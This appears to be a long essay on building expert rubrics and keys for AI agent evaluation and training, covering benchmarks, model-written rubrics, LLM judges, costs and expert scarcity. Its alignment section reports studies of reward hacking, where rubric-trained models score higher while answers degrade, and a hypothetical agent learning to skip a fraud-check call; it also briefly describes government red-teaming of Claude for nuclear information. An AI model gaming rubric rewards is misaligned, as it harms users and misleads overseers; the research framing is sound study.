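Haste and prize money don't explain every expert error. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from world experts, who would typically need up to a day to solve one in their own field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong, but when the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems were all correct, and its final score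 was 49 out of 50.

Here too, a mismatch with the key prompted the second look. A matching answer is fairly good evidence in this case, because two people are unlikely to arrive at the same complicated number by accident. But some experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so an expert and an agent could still have made the same mistake.

A strong model is therefore a cheap way to look for errors in a key. The team can have it attempt every task, then ask an expert to recheck each answer that differs from the key and a random sample of those that match. This works well for physics, where a careful calculation can show which answer is right, but less well for unwritten practice. In the invented example, a model could produce a persuasive argument that the clerk was wrong to hold an invoice because every figure matched, and nothing in the file would disprove it. Someone who knows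 the work should decide such cases.

### What to do when experts split

If experts still disagree after the team has supplied the missing context and corrected obvious errors, the team can press them for a single verdict, keep both verdicts, or drop the item.

| Choice | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Force a consensus | One clear standard for the agent and the grader | More expert hours, and a reasonable minority view disappears |
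| Keep both verdicts | The score shows which failures are disputed | More graders per item, and the agent still doesn't know what to do |
| Drop the item | Almost no extra work | The test loses hard cases and becomes easier |

Settling disagreements between experts can be expensive. HealthBench's physicians split on about 6,640 cases. Having a third physician spend ten minutes on each would take about 1,100 hours and cost $166,000 at $150 an hour. A third vote also produces a majority even when the profession is evenly divided, so a result that depends on chance could be mistaken for a standard. Having the experts discuss their reasons would be more useful, but it takes longer, and the group may simply defer to its most senior member.

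Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the full range of verdicts, so that evaluators can distinguish a model that was wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. This needs more than two graders, because a one-to-one split is little evidence of how common each view is. Keeping more than one verdict is easiest when both answers are clearly acceptable. For example, after two of the physics problems turned out not to specify a convention, Chandra and colleagues accepted the answers that followed from each convention the agents had used.

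Disputed items are often the ones that need an expert's judgement. Dropping them takes little effort, but the items that remain can be too easy, as with HealthBench's consensus set. Zhai and colleagues found a good compromise for their 689 uncertain questions, over a quarter of HLE, by publishing them as a separate group with notes on why each was uncertain and what kind of specialist could resolve it. A company could do the same and leave disputed items out of the main score until it finds someone to settle them.

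An agent's instructions leave less room for disagreement between experts, because the agent has to act. Suppose that in the invented example one clerk phones about every change of bank details, while the other phones only if the invoice is for more than $1,000. The second clerk knows the risk but thinks that small frauds cost less than the hours spent phoning, and she may be right. Asking a third clerk wouldn't settle this, because the clerks disagree about how much risk the company should take. The finance manager has to decide that, and the clerks can then write the instruction and the test to match.

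## Making scarce expert hours go further

Writing one good test task can take a professional more than a day. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung et al., 2025) describes 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting that 38 professionals wrote without help from language models. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, including writing the rubric and grading three models' answers, for a total of 800 to 1,600 hours. Even so, reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the rubric criteria.

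Few companies can afford expert time for every test they need. They can use less of it by having models write the rubrics, reusing what experts have already written, or having a model do the scoring.

### Writing the guidance once

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, went furthest in handing the rubrics over to models. Their system, published in September 2026, writes rubrics for agents that do financial research. Experts write a library of principles about what good investment research requires. The system then works in three stages:

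1. Models group analysts' past questions by the kind of analysis they need and write general criteria for each group, with no company names, dates or figures. Experts screen the resulting bank and remove duplicate or unnecessary tasks. The finished bank has 200 tasks and 1,224 criteria.
2. For each new question, an agent separates the type of task from particulars such as the company and the period. If a task in the bank fits completely, the agent uses its criteria. Otherwise it writes new ones from the principles. It does this before looking up any figures, so that what it finds can't influence what it decides to test.
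3. A writer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, works out the correct values and supports each with a source or a calculation. A reviewer model from another company, Claude Opus 5, reopens the sources and recalculates the values. Ordinary code checks that the points add up to 100 and that more than half reward what the question asked for. If a rubric keeps failing, the system stops and asks a person.

Experts therefore don't write or check individual rubrics unless something goes wrong.

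Lee and colleagues ran the system on questions from three finance benchmarks that already had expert rubrics, then scored the same eight models' answers with both the expert and the generated rubrics. In the table, ranking agreement is a rank correlation, and a criterion counts as recovered only if the generated rubric also gives the expert's expected value.

| Benchmark | Agreement in ranking | Average difference in score | Expert criteria recovered | Recovered by a model writing in one step |
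|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 0.616 | 19.0 points | 60.8% | 32.5% |
| FrontierFinance | 0.510 | 22.2 points | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.678 | 19.2 points | 80.8% | 46.4% |

The expected values are the most impressive part. EvalAgent, a rival method that collects criteria from web pages, covered 89.9% of the BigFinanceBench criteria when the expected values didn't have to match, but only 24.2% when they did.

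The system clearly led in ranking only on BigFinanceBench, and EvalAgent was slightly ahead on FrontierFinance. The scores also differed from the experts' by about 20 points out of 100. A company could use such rubrics to compare two agents, but it shouldn't reuse a pass mark it set with expert rubrics.

It's also unclear how much the experts' guidance contributed. Without the task bank, the system still recovered 56.0% of the BigFinanceBench criteria. Without the reviews, in which models check each other's figures, it recovered 41.9%, so the reviews seem to matter more than the bank. Both tests kept the experts' principles, and nobody has tested the system without them.

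### What the analysts preferred

An expert rubric can be a poor standard, so Lee and colleagues also asked three experienced analysts to compare the expert and generated rubrics for each of 45 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of the 135 comparisons and the expert one in 21, with 7 ties. All three analysts preferred the generated rubrics overall.

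The analysts worked in-house, and the task bank grew out of in-house analysts' questions, so they may have been inclined to favor the kind of rubric the system produces. The review also wasn't perfectly blind. The generated rubrics allocated 100 points in tenths of a point while the expert ones used whole numbers, so an analyst might eventually have guessed which were which. An independent team of analysts might still prefer the generated rubrics, but probably by less.

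The analysts' objections show how much judging a rubric depends on taste. One wanted credit for every step of a calculation and complained that a generated rubric "can't show which quarter went wrong". Another objected that an answer would earn 12.4 points for finding only the starting revenues. All three disliked a rubric that gave half the points for a new chief executive's name and start date, when the question was mostly about the share price. A company could settle in its guidance whether to give credit for each step, but the system would still make mistakes like the one all three disliked.

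The expert rubrics had faults too, with factual errors in three of the 45. One listed a 2024 revenue decline for two Intel divisions whose revenue had grown that year.

In a separate test on ProfBench's finance tasks, results from the generated rubrics matched human graders' choice of the better answer in 22 of 26 pairs, compared with 20 for EvalAgent. The sample is too small to show which method is better.

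### Correcting a model's draft

A more cautious company could have an expert correct every model-drafted rubric. Rubricon, a method by Tkachenko and colleagues, is meant to give the expert a better draft. A model writes five rubrics, and the method keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then checks that rubric for gaps, partly by generating deliberately bad answers and asking another model what is wrong with them. Finally, it deletes criteria that the weak model's answers meet clearly more often than the strong model's.

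Two rounds of this raised the average correlation with expert rubrics from 0.359 for a first draft to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the next best method. The gains are modest and take a lot of computing.

The last step could also delete the criteria an expert would add. In the invented invoice example, suppose a strong model finds that every figure matches and pays the new account without asking anyone, while a weak model gets confused and asks a clerk. The weak model would meet the criterion about new bank details more often, so the method would treat the criterion as a mistake.

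Tkachenko and colleagues expect experts to spend far less time reviewing a generated rubric than writing one from scratch. That is plausible, but the saving may be smaller than they expect, since people still spent 75 minutes on each of PPT-EVAL's model-drafted rubrics.

### Imitating existing rubrics

A team that already has expert rubrics can give them to a model as examples for writing new ones. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein tested this on 300 HealthBench questions with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. The correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from physicians' rubrics was 0.426 with no examples, 0.466 with 20 random examples and 0.495 with examples from similar questions. It rose to 0.545 when they also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the choice of examples accounts for only part of the improvement.

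Given examples from similar questions, the model missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%, by the stricter of two measures. The share of its own criteria that matched nothing in the physicians' rubrics fell from 56% to 42%, but it repeated itself more.

One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Without examples, the model mostly wrote general warnings about urgency. With examples, its criteria called for practical advice on arranging transport, but they both rewarded recommending a transfer and penalised failing to recommend one. They also omitted what to do about a prolapsed umbilical cord, which the physicians had covered.

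Examples seem to teach a model what an expert rubric looks like and which concerns come up often, but the model can't learn an exception from them if none of them contains it. A company starting from nothing should therefore take particular care over its first few dozen rubrics, since the later ones will have the same gaps.

### Starting from published guidelines

Some professions have already had experts write down their standards. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built a medical test from a US guideline on lung cancer. An agent searched the guideline and the research behind it, following citations up to three steps back, and turned the evidence into criteria. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, or about 18 per question. The agent sorted the positive criteria into what an answer must, should and could usefully include. One dangerous recommendation reduces the whole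 score to zero.

The automated verdicts agreed with those of five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The paper's abstract presents this as support for the questions, but the detailed account describes it as a test of the model judges. The result shows that models can apply these criteria much as clinicians would, but not that clinicians would have written the same criteria. Chen and colleagues still consider human validation essential.

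The method also discards any case that the evidence can't at least partly support. This makes every criterion traceable, but it leaves out what clinicians know beyond the guideline. Only seven of the 92 questions are about decisions where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* notes that other rubrics similarly draw on statutes and financial guidelines. This should work well for published rules, but in the invented example, no guideline would mention that the company's clerks accept freight surcharges above the 2% limit.

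### Leaving the scoring to models

Once a rubric exists, a model can apply it cheaply. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up a model to grade work that people had already graded. The simplest gave the model the whole rubric at once. The others split the rubric into items or smaller criteria, had a model rewrite it in more detail, or used software to tune the instructions on artificial examples.

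The table shows GPT-4.1's average error as a share of the marking scale. "Split up" means separate items for the biology and DNA tasks, and smaller weighted criteria for the other two.

| Work graded | Whole rubric | Split up | Rewritten by a model | Tuned by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| Agents ordering DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |
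| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |

The simplest method was the best or nearly the best every time, while the elaborate ones sometimes failed badly. Smaller models did better on the biology answers when they checked one item at a time. It makes sense to try the simple method first, but all the models are now old, so a team should repeat the comparison on its own work.

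GPT-4.1 also graded at least as accurately as people without expertise. Three administrative assistants had an average error of 15.9% on the essays, and three research assistants with little biology background had an average error of 18.7% on the biology answers. The model cost less than a thousandth as much. Its advantage in biology wasn't statistically significant in the strictest analysis, and six people is a tiny sample. Still, the result is a good reason to stop paying crowdworkers to apply rubrics. It is weaker evidence about experts, because their grades were the standard for measuring the other graders' errors.

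### How closely model judges match experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems et al., 2024) compared a model's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The experts and the model chose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions per field. The model agreed with the experts on the overall choice 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, while guessing would give about 50%. If each answer was equally likely to win, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.36 and 0.28.

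GAPS's 0.77 is much higher. Its models were newer, but they also had specific criteria to check, whereas Szymanski's judge had to decide which answer was better overall. The criteria probably explain more of the difference than the newer models do. OpenAI's grader for GDPval was also newer than Szymanski's judge, but it too compared whole pieces of work, and it agreed with an expert only 66% of the time. On RubricBench, human-written criteria improved judges by about 27 points.

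Model judges make mistakes even when they have good criteria. On ProfBench, experts who checked the same answers against the same criteria agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.91. The best model judge scored 79 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Wang and colleagues chose a judge that cost $0.70 to run on half the benchmark. Its overall scores for three models were still within about 1.3 points of the human result, because its individual errors largely cancelled out. A company can therefore rely on such a judge more for comparing two agents than for deciding whether a particular memo is safe to send.

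### Models that write their own tests

Models acting as judges can favour their own answers, but the effect was small on ProfBench with human-written criteria. OpenAI's o3, at its highest reasoning setting, overrated its own answers by 2.0 points and two other models' answers by 0.5 and 0.8.

The bias may be much larger when a model also writes the rubric. Wang and colleagues point to DeepResearch-Bench, which grades research reports using criteria and reference answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Gemini scored over 97% of the maximum on each of the test's four dimensions, far ahead of every other model. It scored 60.3% on ProfBench, where humans wrote the criteria.

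ProfBench's tasks are much harder, so bias can't account for the whole gap. But the bias is easy to explain, because a model that leaves something out of its answer will probably leave it out of the rubric too. A team should at least avoid using the same model to write the rubric, do the work and judge it. Models from different companies may still miss some of the same things, so experts should check a sample.

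### When rubrics expire

A correct rubric can become wrong when prices change, courts overturn decisions, or medical societies revise their advice. GAPS used version 3.2025 of its lung cancer guideline and froze the evidence at that point. The version number suggests that the guideline had already changed twice that year.

Finance benchmarks use different methods to keep their answers from going out of date. BigFinanceBench puts a date in each question, which keeps the answer correct but limits the test to the past. FrontierFinance proposes having experts update the items periodically, and Finance Agent Benchmark issues new releases. Updates and new releases both repeat the expert work item by item.

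With shared guidance, experts would revise a principle once and models would rewrite the rubrics. If only the figures had changed, the models could look up the new ones without expert help. This is FinAutoRubric's most attractive promise, but Lee and colleagues didn't test revising the guidance, and they acknowledge that they still need to measure whether the system treats the same task consistently. If it doesn't, an agent's score could fall after an update because the new rubric was stricter. A company can check for this by using the new rubrics to rescore work that experts have already judged.

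Suppose the invented company raises its payment limit from 2% to 3%, and 300 of its rubrics mention the limit. At 15 minutes each, correcting them by hand would take 75 hours. Changing the guidance would take perhaps an hour, but checking 50 of the rewritten rubrics at an hour each would bring the total to 51 hours. Searching for the old limit and replacing it would be quicker than either, because only one number changes. Shared guidance saves more time when a change affects the reasoning in many rubrics, as it would if the company decided that a bank's own check could replace the telephone call.

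Shared guidance also spreads mistakes. If a clerk forgets to mention the call, all 500 rubrics will probably lack it, whereas if several clerks had written the rubrics separately, at least some would have included it. A second expert should therefore look for cases where the guidance fails before any model uses it.

GAPS and FinAutoRubric both record the source of each criterion, so a script could list the criteria to recheck when a guideline changes. Unwritten practice, however, can change without any record. If the clerks start phoning only about large invoices, the company won't find out unless it asks them, so it should probably ask once or twice a year.

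### What 500 rubrics would cost

Suppose a company needs 500 rubrics and an expert would take three hours to write each one, for a total of 1,500 hours. The company could instead have experts spend 60 hours writing guidance, use models to write the rubrics, and have experts audit a random 10%. If checking a rubric takes an hour, the audit would take 50 hours, bringing the total to 110 expert hours.

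All of these figures are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that a faulty rubric takes three hours to rewrite and that experts make no mistakes. It leaves out the cost of engineers and computing. FinAutoRubric, for example, allows its models almost two hours per question.

The plan saves 1,390 hours, but experts audit only 50 of the 500 generated rubrics. If 20% of the rubrics are faulty, experts will find and rewrite about ten, and about 90 faulty ones will remain in use. If experts instead check all 500 and rewrite the 100 faulty ones, the plan takes 60 + 500 + 300 = 860 hours. With this full check, the plan no longer saves time once about 63% of the rubrics are faulty.

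If the company keeps to the 10% audit, the answer depends on what each missed fault eventually costs in expert time, for instance to work out why an agent with excellent scores keeps making the same mistake. If a share *e* of the rubrics is faulty and each missed fault costs *c* hours, the total is:

110 + 150*e* + 450*ec*

The 150*e* is for rewriting the faulty rubrics in the audit, and the 450*ec* is for the ones it misses.

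| Expert hours lost per missed fault | Error rate at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|
| 3 | 93% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

This is slightly biased against the models, because experts make mistakes too. If 7% of handwritten rubrics were also faulty, roughly the rate of factual errors Lee and colleagues found in their 45, the 10% in the third row would rise to about 18%.

A small audit can't confirm a very low error rate. Even if experts find nothing wrong with the 50 rubrics, the true rate could be as high as 6%. That is reassuring if a missed fault wastes 10 hours, but not if it wastes 100. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 3%, experts would need to check about 100 rubrics and find no faults, which would add only 50 hours. Mistakes in rubrics that involve a new bank account could lose the most money, so the company could also have experts check all of those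 and sample the rest.

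## How a shortage of experts limits alignment in specialized sectors

A criterion missing from a rubric can do more harm in training than in a test. In a test, the omission makes the score misleading but doesn't change the model. If a developer uses the rubric as a reward in training, the model changes its behaviour to raise the score and may learn to sacrifice whatever the rubric omits. A shortage of experts could leave such gaps in rubrics and so limit alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves intend, within acceptable limits.

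### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a judge or a program scores the attempts, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This is easiest in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to medicine and science by having a model judge score each attempt against a rubric.

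The small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question. In one version of the method, the reward was the total weight of the criteria an answer met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. In another version, which worked slightly better, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

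To compare sources of rubrics, the team trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

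The physicians' rubrics beat the unaided model's by 2.8 points, but rubrics that a model wrote with a good example answer did at least as well as the physicians'. This is encouraging where expert time is short, since writing one good answer is probably quicker than writing a rubric. However, the team's main comparisons used GPT-4o-mini both to give rewards and to score the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning which flaws GPT-4o-mini fails to penalize.

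### What models do with incomplete rubrics

When no criterion mentions a good habit, training weakens the habit if it interferes with something that earns points, but may otherwise leave it intact.

Suppose the company in the invented invoice example trains its agent with a ten-point rubric that gives seven points for an accurate note and three for paying the same day. No criterion covers new bank details. An attempt that holds the invoice for a phone call scores 70%, while one that pays the thief scores 100%. After training on enough invoices like this, the agent will stop waiting for the call, even if it was careful at first.

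Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a case of a model gaining points while its answers got worse. They trained a version of the same small model on 12,519 medical questions with automatically generated rubrics. They used a fairly reliable judge in training, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the model's answers from before and after training.

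The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on whether the answer was true or on what it left out. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

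All the judges were models, and a strong bias against long answers may have lowered their scores for other qualities too. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown what caused the decline. But the result is hard to dismiss, because the same judges reversed their verdict when they graded without the rubric.

Having experts write the rubrics would probably solve only part of the problem. HealthBench's physicians gave 76.1% of the weight to things an answer should contain, and the researchers saw a similar pattern on HealthBench questions. A team that hires experts should therefore ask them what a good answer should leave out.

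Careless judging makes the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini assigned the rewards, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases across all the runs, a criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. A model can therefore exploit a badly worded criterion that would only annoy a human grader.

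Researchers have begun looking for remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model can't score well by following a template, but this can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts. A repair might add the missing criterion if the model making it can predict the failure, but that seems unlikely when the failure involves an exception known only to the staff of one office.

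### What public tests leave out

Developers rarely publish the rubrics they use in training, so outsiders can't see which professions the rubrics cover. But public benchmarks give a rough idea of where expert effort has gone.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations with the highest total wages in nine large sectors, limited to those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. They excluded tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. They also supplied all the context in each request, although finding out what somebody wants is a large part of many jobs. These choices were reasonable for a first version, but they exclude much of what the invented clerk does. Her rule about new bank details is unwritten, she probably uses the company's own accounting system, and her most important step is a phone call.

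Finance has many more public tests, but they cover a narrow part of the industry. *PortBench* (2026) notes that tests in which an agent trades over time usually cover only shares or cryptocurrencies. *FinTradeBench* (2026), *LiveSearch* (2026) and *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) each acknowledge their own gaps.

| Benchmark | What it covers | What it leaves out or covers weakly |
|---|---|---|
| *FinTradeBench* | Companies in the NASDAQ-100, mostly large American ones | Small companies, foreign markets, bonds, commodities, derivatives, currencies |
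| *LiveSearch* | Shares, funds, indices, economic data | Insurance, structured credit, derivatives, commodities, currencies |
| *FINESSE-Bench* | Financial reporting, corporate finance, technical analysis, derivatives trading | Compliance, bank risk models, insurance, company liquidity, financial law |

Limited access to data probably explains these gaps more than a shortage of experts does. There are plenty of insurance specialists, but LiveSearch covers insurance weakly because its data source does. Listed companies have to publish their accounts and their share prices are public, while an insurer's claims files are private. Hiring more actuaries would help only if an insurer also shared its files or the actuaries invented realistic ones.

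### One country's medicine

Some professions need different criteria in different countries. An answer that follows an American medical guideline could recommend a drug that a Chinese hospital doesn't stock, or a referral that China's health system doesn't offer.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical benchmark for China built with 141 physicians. It has 2,500 cases in 36 specialties, and each case has 30 criteria. The physicians based the criteria on guidelines and local practice, and included some on compliance with local regulations. About 42% of the criteria apply to a single case, which limits how much of this work anyone can reuse, even within China.

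The benchmark gives plausible grounds for using local criteria, but it doesn't measure how much they matter. To measure this, the team could ask foreign physicians to write their own criteria for a hundred of the cases and check whether the models' ranking changes.

Physicians also answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded their answers. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30. Eleven models met between 39.6% and 52.1%. These scores don't show that the models are better doctors, because GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers and physicians write more briefly. The benchmark also doesn't give extra weight to dangerous mistakes.

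The physicians' low score is better evidence of a problem with the rubrics than of poor answers. ClinConsensus's main measure gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria, and the median physician's answer met nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score zero. The 30 criteria probably describe everything a doctor could usefully say rather than what a good doctor would say, though the physicians may simply have been careless. Because the criteria all count equally, a model trained on them might learn to write the long answers that Mahmoud's panel disliked.

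Repeating the work in other countries would be feasible. At 141 physicians per country, 50 countries would need about 7,000, which is a lot to organise but a tiny share of the world's doctors. It would be harder for small countries and rare specialties, because they have fewer experts and offer developers less benefit.

### Virology and nuclear weapons

In a few fields, hardly anyone can check a model's work. A model should help someone who is developing a vaccine and refuse someone who wants to build a weapon, but their questions can look alike. It may take a specialist to tell which details matter.

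The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the 107 questions that don't require images and reports that experts got 21.1% right. The experts apparently answered only subsets of questions chosen for them.

The experts' score of 21.1% on the virology test suggests that the field is split into such narrow specialties that a qualified person often can't answer a colleague's question. It could also mean that some of the official answers are wrong, as they were in Humanity's Last Exam. A developer that doubts an answer may find only a few people who can settle it. The test sensibly leaves out hazardous material, so it measures skills close to the dangerous ones, and developers have to guess about the dangerous skills themselves.

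The law restricts who may know sensitive information about nuclear weapons. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to test Claude. Starting in April 2024, in a top secret environment, NNSA staff tried to get Claude to reveal dangerous information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

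After a year of this, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that people outside the classified system could read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. It then used a model to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, and the agency checked that the classifier had sorted them correctly. The process used very little of the experts' knowledge directly, since they only wrote one list and checked examples.

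The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, whereas conversations about nuclear weapons are rare in real use. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier raises false alarms. If the test had 80 harmless prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of flagging none of them, yet it would raise 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. In real use, the classifier did flag some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East, which a later check cleared.

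Anthropic also can't know what the agency kept off the list. A company that suspects a gap in its invoice rubric can ask another clerk, but Anthropic can't pay for a second opinion on classified information. In June 2026 the agency opened its first cloud system approved for secret nuclear data (NNSA, 2026). The system might eventually make testing commercial models easier, but the announcement is about the government's own research computing and doesn't mention such testing.

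### Mental health

Mental health has many more experts, but also far more conversations that need them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same share, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. No group of clinicians could read all those conversations, so their judgement has to reach the model through training and tests.

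OpenAI wrote guides that define good and bad replies, and outside experts reviewed the definitions. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies or rated how safe they were. Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared over 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

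In May 2026, OpenAI addressed conversations in which danger emerges gradually. Clinicians advised on how much of the earlier conversation the model should consider and for how long. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

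Outside tests confirm much of the progress. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published results for 77 model versions from more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users. Over 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours it measured. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests conversations of up to 20 turns, also found that current models can do very well when risk emerges slowly.

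The remaining weaknesses are mostly in less obvious cases. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic in which models handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. The test used 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at noticing distress but often don't refer people to help.

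Models have improved most where clinicians know what a good reply looks like and have written it down. We would expect this if missing criteria were holding models back. But ambiguous cases are also harder for clinicians, so models might lag on them even with perfect rubrics.

Clinicians don't seem to have been hard to find for mental health tests. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a new public test that more than 80 licensed experts helped build. OpenAI says earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and left out much of what people discuss with chatbots, such as everyday stress and difficult relationships. Developers and researchers could probably have recruited clinicians to cover these subjects sooner if they had made it a priority.

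### Is scarcity really the limit?

A shortage of specialists matters mainly if alignment training doesn't carry over easily from one field to another. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is generally true, teaching a model to be careful about drug doses may not make it careful about bank details, and each field will need examples from its own experts.

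*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is consistent with the scarcity argument, since developers depend most on rubrics for open-ended work. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, because programs can check mathematical answers at almost no cost, and mathematics would keep that advantage even if experts were plentiful.

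*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) is the best evidence that a shortage of experts may limit alignment less than it seems. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut their own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training them directly on cases like the test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. A few experts who explain their reasons might therefore achieve more than many who supply examples.

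It isn't clear that this would work for professional exceptions. A current model has probably read about invoice fraud, so general caution might be enough to make it hold an invoice with new bank details. But it couldn't infer from good character alone that this particular company accepts freight surcharges above the 2% limit.

The low cost of expert time also weakens the scarcity argument. At seven hours per task plus reviews, GDPval's 30 tasks for one occupation would take about 285 expert hours, or about $43,000 at $150 an hour. Doing the same for all 831 occupations in the US wage data that Patwardhan and colleagues used would cost about $36 million in expert time. That is less than 0.5% of the $10 billion or more that AI companies are thought to have spent on training data in 2025.

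But 30 tasks can't cover a profession's exceptions. Having 3,000 tasks per occupation would cost about $3.6 billion, over a third of that spending, and the cost would recur as the professions changed. The argument depends heavily on how many cases a model needs before it can handle the rest, and nobody has measured this for most professions.

Agents can also learn from records of past work, as Cho and colleagues showed with tutoring conversations. But the records must show how people did the work, and the developer must be able to get them without violating clients' privacy.

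To test both sides, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same general principles and reasons, then train one further on several hundred criteria from specialists in a field such as insurance. Other specialists in that field, who hadn't seen the criteria, would test both copies on awkward cases from their own careers.

If the extra training made a large difference, the argument that a shortage of experts limits alignment would be much stronger, especially if adding more criteria kept helping. Refuting that argument would require showing that the general model did almost as well, or at least that it stopped and asked when it met an exception it didn't know. The model would also have to handle routine cases without asking, since an agent that asks about every claim is safe but useless.

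Nobody has run such an experiment, but a shortage of experts is probably a hard limit only in small or secret fields such as virology and nuclear weapons. In most professions, developers could find enough experts to make a decent start. They are more likely to lack private records, permission to use them, or a commercial reason to do the work.

### Whose standard becomes the rule

Even when there are enough experts, someone has to choose which ones to consult, and it is usually the organisation that builds the test. OpenAI recruited its own network of clinicians. ClinConsensus comes from Alibaba, which also makes two of the models the benchmark tested. Transluce's experts came from bodies such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, but its study relied partly on data and access from the companies it was testing. It did publish its rubrics and a template of its agreements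 with those companies, so outsiders can judge the arrangement.

HealthBench has become the core of health testing in reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). Sharing a test saves a lot of expert time, but the preferences of 262 physicians chosen by one company can then influence its competitors' models too.

Experts also disagree with each other. OpenAI's clinicians differed on roughly a quarter of the replies they rated, and in those cases the company in effect decides which view its model learns.

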